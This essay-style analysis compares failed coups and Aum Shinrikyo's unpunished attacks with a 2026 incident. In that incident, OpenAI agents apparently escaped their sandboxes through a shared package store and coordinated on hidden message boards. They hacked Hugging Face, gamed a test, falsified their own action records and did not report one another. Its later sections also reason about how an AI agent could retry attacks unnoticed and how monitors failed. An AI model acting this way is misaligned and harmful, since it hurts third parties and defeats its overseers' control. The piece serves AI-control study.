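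A failed coup might also frighten a ruler into making concessions. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found that a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled an authoritarian country's chance of becoming a democracy. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, examined the thirteen transitions behind that result. In six of them, a successful coup happened at about the same time as the failed one, and in five more the ruler fell in some other way, such as mass protest or assassination. That left only Zambia and Madagascar, and in Madagascar the transition seems to have begun before the coup attempt.

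Powell and colleagues concluded that a failed coup tends to push a country further along the path it was already on. The leader who survives it gets rid of opponents of their agenda, whether that is reform or autocracy, and the plotters end up weaker.

Purges after a failed coup resemble the repairs in Lohn's model of layered defences, but rulers often also remove people who had no part in the plot. One group's failure can therefore ruin the chances of another group that was still waiting to act.

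### What the next plotter learns

Other officers also learn something about their own chances when a coup fails. Suppose they think a ruler is equally likely to be weak, which gives a coup a 60% chance of success, or strong, which gives it a 10% chance. Before anyone tries, they would put the chance of success at 35%. A failed coup makes it more likely that the ruler is strong, so their estimate for the next attempt falls to about 25%. The failures are correlated because whatever defeated the first attempt may well defeat the second.

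How much plotters should learn from a failed coup depends on how much luck was involved. Suppose a coup would have a 40% chance against a weak ruler and a 30% chance against a strong one, and the plotters think the two are equally likely. A failure then lowers their estimate of a coup's chances only from 35% to 34.6%. Coups often fail through accidents, so plotters may reasonably think the same plan could work next time. But the ruler is now on the alert and may have replaced the officers the plan relied on.

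Plotters may also learn from coups in other countries, although researchers disagree about how much. In an article on allAfrica, Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell argue that plotters watch foreign coups closely and copy one once the rewards look worth the risk and they have the means to act. The Free Officers took power in Egypt in 1952, but officers in Iraq did not successfully follow their example until 1958, by which time the Egyptian leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had become a hero across the region. Rulers were also watching, and the governments of Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered several conspiracies in time. Other scholars, including Naunihal Singh and Michael Miller, think that plotters look mainly at conditions in their own country, and that coups cluster in a region because its countries have similar problems.

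African countries had between 37 and 44 coup attempts in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, but only 23 in the 2000s and 21 in the 2010s. Chin and Kirkpatrick report that observers credited part of the fall to sanctions and to foreign governments' refusal to recognise new military rulers. Unlike executing failed plotters, those measures reduce the rewards of a successful coup. In the wave of coups in Africa since 2020, Ben Hammou and Powell count 11 successes and five failures. The consequences for those who took power have often been mild.

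The fifth failure was in Benin, where armed men in military dress announced on state television on 7 December 2025 that they had suspended the constitution and taken control. The government had regained full control by the next day. A week earlier, officers in Guinea-Bissau had succeeded in deposing their president, and an army unit in Madagascar had done the same in October. Within Benin, support for military rule had grown from less than 11% in a survey round that ended in 2013 to about a third. The plotters thus had encouragement from abroad and at home, but they could not tell from either whether enough of Benin's army would follow.

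Plotters have little time to win once they have announced themselves. Cecily Brewer writes in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations guide for American officials, that reversing a coup often takes quick and decisive action, and depends on how much support and control the original leader keeps.

### Second chances

Sudan had 17 coup attempts between independence and 2022, and the average African state has had four. Haiti and Venezuela have each had 13 attempts since 1950; nine of Haiti's succeeded and none of Venezuela's did. A ruler faces opponents who can try many times, and the best-organised attempt may be the one that matters, which is the strongest-link reading. The weakest-link reading usually fits the plotters' position better, because a single mistake can get them killed or end their careers.

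After the 1971 coup attempt in Sierra Leone, the government tried Bangura for treason and executed him. Zbiri went into hiding in Algeria, organised several attempts to assassinate Boumédiène, and fled to Tunisia within a year. Members of Cameroon's Republican Guard rebelled against President Paul Biya in April 1984. The government disbanded the guard and executed most of the officers involved or gave them long prison terms. After a captain in Benin led a failed coup in January 1975, the authorities imprisoned him, and courts sentenced seven plotters to death and five to life in prison.

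Adolf Hitler was punished far more lightly. On 8 November 1923, he and his followers took over a meeting in a Munich beer hall and declared the government deposed. They marched through the city the next day until police opened fire and scattered them. Hitler was arrested two days later. The court could have deported him to Austria, where he was born, but the judges were sympathetic and sentenced him to five years in prison with the prospect of early release. He was free by the end of 1924. The authorities had banned the Nazi party, but he refounded it in February 1925.

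Hitler decided that the Nazi Party should compete in elections rather than attempt another coup, while it built up its organisation and kept its private army. It won only 2.6% of the vote in 1928. In July 1932, in the middle of an economic depression, it won 37%, and the following January the president appointed Hitler chancellor. He then used the powers of the office to dismantle Germany's democracy.

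Hugo Chávez, a Venezuelan lieutenant colonel, led an attempt to overthrow President Carlos Andrés Pérez on 4 February 1992. His troops took several cities but failed to capture Pérez, and Chávez surrendered. The government let him speak on television to tell the remaining rebels to lay down their arms. He told them that they had not achieved their goals "for now", and the broadcast made him famous. Other officers attempted another coup that November, while he was in prison, and also failed. A new president, Rafael Caldera, dropped the charges against Chávez in 1994. Chávez later founded a party and won the presidential election of December 1998.

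In both cases the authorities saw the attempt, defeated it and caught its leader. But they lacked terminal detection, meaning that the probability *h* that being caught ends the campaign was low. Courts and presidents set *h* through their decisions on punishment and release. Failure also gave both leaders a national audience they had not had before, Hitler through his trial and Chávez through his surrender. Unlike a coup plotter in a dictatorship, both could seek the same office by legal means, so a government that guarded only against another armed attempt would have missed them.

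Hitler and Chávez are well known because they eventually won, so their cases are weak evidence of how often lenient treatment leads to a second bid. The coup datasets cannot easily settle this either, because they count events by country and do not track individual plotters across attempts.

### Plotters and AI agents

Coup plotters need recruits, and anyone they approach can report them. If each of twenty recruits has an independent 5% chance of informing the government, the chance that at least one does is 64%. This is one reason so many plots end before the attempt. An AI agent that can do all the work itself avoids this risk. If it needs help from people, or from other AI systems that might report it, the same calculation applies.

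Coup plotters also cannot hide a failed attempt. They go on television to convince other soldiers that they have already won, as in Benin, so everyone knows who they are if they lose. Only those who give up at the planning stage can fail unnoticed and try again later. An AI agent that probes a server does not need to announce the attempt to anyone.

Executing a coup leader destroys that person's skills and contacts, so the next plotter has to start largely from scratch. Shutting down one copy of an AI model does no such damage if other copies survive. But a developer that controls every copy could follow the "one and done" rule and purge them all, which is more than any dictator can do to potential plotters.

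The success rate of about half is the figure least likely to apply to AI, because it reflects the plotters' fear of what happens if they lose. An agent that loses nothing by failing has no reason to wait for good odds, so we should expect it to make many poor attempts and succeed in only a small share of them. An agent that expected its developers to shut it down permanently after one mistake would be in much the same position as the plotters. It might then make no attempt until it had a good chance of winning, so the absence of earlier failures should not do much to reassure the people watching it.

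## Aum Shinrikyo's unpunished failures

Hitler and Chávez turned to elections after their coups failed, but the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried an election first. In February 1990 its leader, Shoko Asahara, and 24 followers ran for parliament. The sect spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. Asahara had been predicting an apocalypse since 1985, and the defeat seems to have convinced him that the sect should bring it about itself, by mass killing. The sect later announced its own government with Asahara as "sacred ruler", according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

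By 1995 Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, and *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the group's assets at $1 billion.

Japanese investigators asked the sect's leaders mainly about its chemical attacks, because those had killed people. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, later interviewed several of the leaders, including some on death row, about the biological attacks as well. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reports the results and warns of gaps and uncertainties. The interviews began more than a decade after the attacks. Much of the account below follows *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project.

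| Date | What the sect attempted | What outsiders noticed | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | To silence a lawyer for members' families, by murdering him, his wife and their baby son | The family's disappearance | Investigated, but arrested nobody |
| Early 1990 | Biological attacks near parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two US naval bases and a rival sect's headquarters | Nothing | Nothing |
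| June 1993 | A biological attack from its own building in Tokyo | A foul smell, with about 100 complaints | Took samples, but did not test them until after March 1995 |
| 27 June 1994 | To kill three judges in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve gas sarin | Eight deaths and more than 600 injuries | Suspected a local resident |
| 20 March 1995 | To disrupt a police search, by releasing sarin on five Tokyo subway trains | 14 deaths and more than 6,000 injuries | Searched the sect's premises two days later and began mass arrests |
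| May and July 1995 | Gas attacks on Tokyo stations | Devices that failed | Continued the arrests |

The biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. The sect also tried to assassinate people with chemical weapons other than sarin. Bleek writes that these attempts always failed, but the Senate staff report that members killed a man this way in Osaka in December 1994.

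The attack in Matsumoto achieved its immediate aim. Three judges were about to rule in a fraud case that landowners had brought against the sect. All three fell ill, and more than a year later the court had still not ruled.

### Interrupted by accident

Aum's leaders lost nothing when the attacks of early 1990 failed, because nobody outside the sect knew about them, whereas coup plotters who fail often lose their lives or their freedom. An unrelated case interrupted the sect's campaign that autumn, when police arrested three of the leaders for fraudulently buying land for a new compound. The police did not know that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant there. One key member later recalled that the sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming. It dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not take up biological weapons again until 1992.

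The police accidentally disrupted the sect again on 9 July 1994, less than two weeks after the attack in Matsumoto. Strong-smelling fumes spread from the sect's compound in Yamanashi Prefecture, near Mount Fuji, and reportedly killed plants nearby. The sect refused to let the police in, and the police did not pursue the matter. But the sect apparently feared that the police would find the equipment it had used in Matsumoto, and destroyed it. The Senate staff suggest that the sect therefore lacked its only tested equipment when it attacked Tokyo the following year.

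*New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the ten main conclusions of Yuki and colleagues. One is that the police were "remarkably lax", but that even occasional or merely expected enforcement greatly disrupted the sect's work. In both 1990 and 1994, the sect disrupted its own work because it overestimated how much the police knew. This protection is fragile, because an attacker that could tell how little the police knew would have kept its facilities and carried on.

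### Why the signs led nowhere

The police had reasons to look closely at Aum years before the Matsumoto attack. In 1989, families complained that the sect was kidnapping and assaulting recruits and their relatives. When the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto disappeared with his family that November, an Aum badge turned up in their home. In September 1993, two members pleaded guilty in Australia to carrying dangerous chemicals on a plane. In April 1994, a group of lawyers told police in Kanagawa Prefecture what Asahara had been saying about sarin.

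The Tokyo government had recognised the sect as a religious corporation in August 1989, and police seemed reluctant to investigate a registered religion. Japan also had no law that specifically banned making poison gas. The columnist David Ignatius, whom Wittes quotes, says that this kept the police from prosecuting the sect even when they had evidence that it was making the gas.

Many of the signs were also hard to interpret. A foul smell over a Tokyo neighbourhood can have many causes, and nobody had been seriously hurt. In 1993 the police collected samples that contained physical evidence of a biological attack, but they left them untested for more than a year and a half, much as an AI company would leave alerts unheeded in 2026.

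In Matsumoto, the police had a plausible suspect from the start, a former chemical salesman who kept various chemicals at his home. Investigators believed he had accidentally released the gas while mixing a herbicide, but none of the compounds in his house could have produced it. Their suspicion delayed the search for other explanations.

Hindsight makes the connections look more obvious than they were. Yuki and colleagues point out that assessing the sect at the time would have been much harder than it was for them, and that even a correct partial understanding would probably have been misleading. This is a weaker excuse for the period after the summer of 1994.

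### Four months of knowing

By early August 1994, police in Nagano Prefecture, which includes Matsumoto, knew that one of the victims was a judge in a case involving Aum. They also knew that a company linked to the sect had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. According to an article from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, they traced the purchases within a month of the attack. In October, the National Police Agency ordered soil tests near the compound in Yamanashi, and on 16 November its laboratory reported traces of sarin.

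The subway attack came 124 days later. Takashi Kakimi, who headed the agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau, described the delay in The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025). On 25 November, his bureau drew up a plan to search the sect's facilities within two to three months, with 600 investigators. On 15 December, senior officials discussed the plan for an hour and decided that a search was premature. On 24 February, the bureau decided to search in early March with about 3,000 investigators.

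Kakimi said the police lacked the evidence to arrest anyone in the two unlawful confinement cases that were meant to justify the search. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's 2025 book, adds that officials feared for the officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency.

The police also had trouble with jurisdiction. Only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa police could investigate Aum. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a large search, but knew of no case in the capital. They might have had one if somebody had tested the samples collected in a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993.

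Meanwhile, the sect had warning that the police might act. On 1 January 1995, a front-page story in the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported sarin residue in the soil outside one of Aum's buildings. On 28 February, members abducted and killed Kiyoshi Kariya, who worked at a notary's office in Tokyo. The crime finally gave the Tokyo police a case, and on 17 March the two forces effectively agreed to search on 22 March. Asahara learned of the likely raid on 18 March and ordered the subway attack. Six of the sect's followers were serving in the Tokyo police, and one of them may have tipped him off.

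The attack was supposed to delay the search and give the leaders time to flee or destroy evidence. It killed 14 people, but the police searched on 22 March anyway.

When Aum's leaders expected a raid in 1990, they dismantled their weapons facilities. When they expected another in 1995, they attacked the subway. By then they had a weapon that had already killed people, and a murder investigation was getting close to them. An attacker that expects detection to end its efforts has little to lose by using whatever it has. Kakimi said that the police should have searched earlier, even though their investigation was incomplete. An earlier search could have prevented the subway attack, but only if the sect did not learn of it in time to attack first.

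### The response after March 1995

By early September 1995, police had carried out more than 500 raids at about 300 locations and arrested 398 followers, including almost all of the leaders. They made arrests for everything from murder to petty traffic offences. Many of these acts were already crimes in 1989, which suggests that the lack of a law against poison gas had been a minor obstacle. The main change was that police had become more determined to use the laws they had.

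Even so, the arrests took months to stop the attacks. On 5 May, a chemical device in a public toilet at Shinjuku station failed to release its gas. Police arrested Asahara on 16 May, and that evening a letter bomb blew the fingers off the left hand of the Tokyo governor's secretary. On 4 July, four more gas devices turned up in station toilets, but none worked. Members still at large could continue the attacks, as IRA members could after Magee's arrest.

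In October 1995, the Tokyo District Court ordered the dissolution of Aum as a religious corporation, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the order the following January. Asahara's trial lasted much longer. A court convicted him in 13 cases and sentenced him to death on 27 February 2004, according to ICSA (2009).

### What the sect learned

Aum had about five years between its first biological attacks and the raids of March 1995, but its biological weapons apparently never worked. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. His theory was mistaken, but it helped turn the sect towards chemical weapons, which were more effective and which it used to kill people. The theory did not help the sect understand why its earlier attacks had failed.

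That would have been difficult in any case. Bleek considers the failure of the biological programme overdetermined, meaning that it faced several obstacles, any one of which might have been enough to stop it. In such a situation, correcting one mistake produces no visible improvement, so the attacker cannot tell that it has made progress.

Suppose a plan has four steps, with two possible methods for each, only one of which works. An attacker who can see which step failed can switch methods there, and will fail at most four times before the whole plan works. If the attacker can see only that the plan failed, it could take fifteen failures to find the one combination out of sixteen that works. Lohn's attacker with a memory, which breaks through one layer of defence after another, is like the first attacker, and so is an AI agent that receives a clear error message at each step. Aum was closer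 to the second, because when it released its biological agents nothing happened, which made it hard to tell which step had failed.

The sect's organisation also made learning harder. Its leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which helped keep it secret but shut out people with skills they lacked. Yuki and colleagues found that the hierarchy also gave power and resources to some people who were poorly placed to judge the programmes. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed those who disagreed about using violence. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* argues that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group is a bad setting for sound scientific judgement.

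Aum learned that it could get away with its crimes, which made it more willing to attack but not much better at it. Japanese experts told the Senate staff that official inaction had given the sect a "delusion of invincibility", and Bleek also thinks the lack of consequences emboldened it. Each crime also tied its leaders more closely to the group, because they could no longer leave without risking prosecution.

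Repeating a method that cannot work achieves nothing, so in a case like Aum's, unpunished failures help only an actor that can work out what is wrong and fix it.

Incompetent groups can still be dangerous. Yuki and colleagues stress that Aum was persistent and had some successes despite its bizarre ideas and many failures, and that its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. They see failures like Aum's more as a warning than a comfort. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that the subway attack could easily have killed tens of thousands of people if the sect had not made mistakes in preparing it.

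Even an attack on that scale would not have given Asahara control of Japan. The sect had money, secrecy and persistence, but almost none of Japan's roughly 125 million people had voted for it. Only about a dozen of its 10,000 members, all from the inner circle, carried out the attacks, and many of those who helped make the weapons probably did not know what they were making.

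## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI failed many times before anyone stopped them. They learned quickly from these failures, unlike Aum Shinrikyo, which failed for years without punishment but learned little. The agents eventually broke into the website Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network.

The agents were trying to finish training tasks and pass a test. Their case shows how retries work, but it is not evidence that AI models want control. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and called their aim "rather narrow".

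Headlines described the agents as "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked experts about the word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward thought the agent had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word only if it meant going far beyond what OpenAI intended, not having malicious goals of its own. But Hobbhahn also disagreed that the system just did as it was told, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

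Most of the details come from two reports published on 26 August 2026, one by OpenAI and the other by researchers at METR and Redwood Research. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking, to find out the most its models could do.

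Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to contact one another. But agents sometimes need to install software, so the sandboxes shared an internal package store that could reach the internet.

Some of the tasks have no solution. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, cite an estimate by the test's creators that the intended attack is impossible for 30% to 40% of the target programs. In its technical report, OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

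An agent can stop once it solves its task, so the agents that kept looking for another way were mostly the stuck ones. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

### From a failed attempt to a clean-up

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that needed files available only on the internet. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package store and failed, and nobody noticed. But it left a file in the store, which showed that agents could write there.

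Four days later, another agent was missing a file for its task and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. By 13 May, others had found such notes and were leaving their own. The agents didn't need to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package store, partly thanks to information in the notes. An internal OpenAI team saw some of this around the same time, but the agents kept their access.

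On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new research model that was meant to be highly persistent. Agents running on this model later carried out most of the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from a conference talk by OpenAI, notes that the new model could benefit from messages its predecessors had left.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages through the store and using it to reach further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, so it continued, and the agents controlled the store for another week.

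Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. Staff who investigated the outage the next day found an administrator's account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the flaw and built a new store, which also erased the agents' messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The agents lost their position because they all depended on one store, and there were so many of them that they broke it. No single attempt had exposed them. An attacker that makes many attempts at once may therefore attract attention even if each attempt would have gone unnoticed on its own.

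### Back online within a day

Three attempts to reach the internet through the new store failed on 6 July, but another succeeded just after midnight on 8 July. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave messages for one another, and that evening an agent with an impossible task set up what became the main message board. Its first message was a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

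In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat for the test, which let them work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. They didn't just submit these flags because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scoring system, and some thought that Hugging Face might hold clues.

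On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent got one of the servers to run its commands. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters.

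By 13 July, the OpenAI agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

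The strongest-link reading fits this part of the attack well. About 700 agents took part, but a single agent found the opening. If it had failed and another had found the flaw, the result would have been much the same.

Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven that an AI analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why they stopped. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

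Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On 19 July they took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

A monitoring tool raised an alert that day, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. By 20 July they had blocked the test entirely. The responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. OpenAI learned from this reply that the unknown attacker was its own agents.

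### What METR and Redwood found

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share used the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning 100 agents wrote when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned access to the scoring system or information about it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

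Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a few that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

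The agents that refused did not report the others. A search of the agents' transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. Human coup plotters cannot count on such silence. If each of the 1,200 agents had had even a 0.25% chance of informing, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one report.

The agents' silence is weak evidence that AI agents never inform on each other. Nearly all of these agents ran on the same model, so their silence is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Some also wrote that they had no way to contact anyone, although they did not look for one. An agent with an obvious button for reporting problems might have behaved differently.

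The investigators had much better data than outsiders usually get. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To test how complete the set was, they looked for the agent behind each of 100 random messages from the board, and found it or a likely candidate in 99 cases. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

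No human could read all this in six days, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators caught only late, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. The figure of 700 attackers also comes from the model's classifications.

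In about 7% of the transcripts, an attacking agent had also falsified part of the record of its own actions. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scoring. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The account of May and June, the decision on 27 June and the events of 19 July therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

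### The price of a failed attempt

When an attempt by one of OpenAI's agents failed, it usually just used up some computing, which OpenAI paid for. Some attempts were riskier because they could crash the agent's sandbox or ruin its score on the test. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments". Many agents took part in them to gain information for the others.

The agents tried to find out, for example, how the scoring system worked. It ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so the agent could not observe it. But an agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the message board when the scoring began. Only the other agents would benefit from the report, and the agent that left the program might fail its task if the program malfunctioned.

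Early versions mostly raised false alarms. A few then confirmed that the idea worked, and on 11 July an agent sent back part of the command that started the scoring. At least a dozen other agents had offered to help it.

Some agents tried another experiment after noticing that their sandboxes occasionally reset themselves. They hoped to trigger a reset on purpose. One agent volunteered to try a risky method and said it would report back, but it never did. The others grew more worried over the next ten minutes, then posted a warning that the damage was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. One agent had lost its run, but any agent that read the warning could avoid the same mistake.

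The agent that coordinated much of this work appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents with little computing time left. The recruiters sometimes pressured these agents. One told a hesitant agent that it had no score to lose and that its information would save hundreds. Another agent got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

Many volunteers thought they had nothing to lose, because they had already seen the flag for their task and expected the scoring system to disqualify them for it. One that still had a lot of computing time left concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others weighed their own chances. The agent that first proposed leaving a program behind deleted its own version minutes before it submitted its answer, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

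A made-up example shows why such experiments can make sense for a group. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing the test, and an experiment would certainly end its run. The experiment has a 5% chance of revealing something that raises the chances of 700 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent itself can only lose by running the experiment, but the group loses 0.1 expected passes and gains 0.35. If the agent has no chance of passing, the group loses nothing.

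A group of people would often struggle to run such experiments because each would rather someone else took the risk, as under Hirshleifer's best-shot rule. Wijk and colleagues looked for this kind of free-riding among the agents and did not notice any. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of cooperating came from training in which they worked together on shared tasks with OpenAI's permission.

It is less clear how much the sacrifices achieved. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scoring system they imagined. OpenAI writes that none of their work improved their scores.

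### What outlived each run

The campaign ran from May to July, but no single agent worked on it throughout. Most runs in the main attack lasted a few days at most, and an agent lost its own memory when its run ended. As with the IRA, the number of retries depends on whether one counts attempts by each member or by the whole organisation, although here the organisation consisted largely of shared files and a shared model.

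The agent that set up the main message board had spent hours on a task it could not solve. The next morning, a new agent started on the same task with a much larger compute allowance. The first agent sent it an encoded file of notes on what the group had tried. The new agent skipped the work already done and became the coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

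Lessons survived in several places, and OpenAI did not clear them all at once:

| Where lessons survived | What later agents could use | When OpenAI dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| The first message board | Requests, methods and credentials | Erased it during the rebuild of 5–6 July |
| The new message boards | Tools, findings and warnings | Disabled them on 20 July |
| Leftover files in the package store | Keys and software from earlier break-ins | Cut the sandboxes off from the store after the alert of 19 July |
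| The research model's weights | Habits that training had rewarded | Locked them by 23 July |

On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents running on a different internal model found a key and some software that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used these to make themselves administrators, as earlier agents had done, without having to repeat the failures that led up to the earlier break-ins.

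The weights are the most worrying item in the table because erasing messages doesn't change them. During training, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards by exploiting flaws in their environments. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit.

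Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The agents that set up the new message system on 8 July ran on this model, which had trained while the old message board and the internet access were still available. So the clean-up had removed the old notes but probably not the tendency to write them. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without that access, so it is hard to say how much difference the training made.

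In Lohn's model, full repair sends a discovered attacker back to the beginning. OpenAI repaired the package store in July, but the attackers did not start from the beginning. They took more than six weeks to get from the first message in May to administrator access, and about five days to get from the new message system to administrator access again, which required a new flaw. The later agents also had far more computing power and a test that directed them to look for flaws, so training can't explain all of the difference.

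### Why being seen did not stop them

People noticed the agents in late May, on 27 June, on 5 July, around 13 July and on 19 July. Only the last detection ended the campaign, and the earlier ones failed to do so for different reasons.

In May, one team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how important the messages were. In June, responders understood much of what was happening and let it continue. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning in detail. A plausible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking did not look out of place. On 5 July, staff found a serious break-in, treated it as a software fault, and then let the agents return. Hugging Face could protect only its own servers and did not know whom to ask to stop the agents.

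Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says in its shorter account of the same day that they *should* have.

Under Clymer and colleagues' "one and done" rule, OpenAI would have withdrawn its agents in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Instead, only one of five detections ended the campaign. If one in five were the usual rate, the attacker in the earlier example, with a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection per attempt, would eventually succeed 33% of the time instead of 9%. One campaign is too little data to estimate this rate, and a company that has had such an incident will probably react faster next time.

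OpenAI also blames a lack of monitoring. It already had AI systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not cover these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI has since studied this incident closely and made its monitors better at recognising the same behaviour. They may do less well against something new. An earlier alert also would not have helped if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. OpenAI's new rules address this problem more directly. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm was false.

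The containment that began on 19 July went much further than the clean-up two weeks earlier. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the package store that they had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym, the source of the task that had started the agents' activity. It also cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks and later removed the package store from them.

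By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had also shut down all work with that family of research models and locked their weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, and of the models derived from it. OpenAI could do this because it held the weights and controlled the computers that ran the copies. But it had overlooked one version from the same family, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

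## How companies and governments responded to the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Many people called the attack a *warning shot*, meaning a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that could lead people to strengthen their defences. If people do respond this way, one agent's failure makes later attempts harder for every agent, including those at other companies. Otherwise, agents can keep failing with little consequence.

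### The debate before the incident

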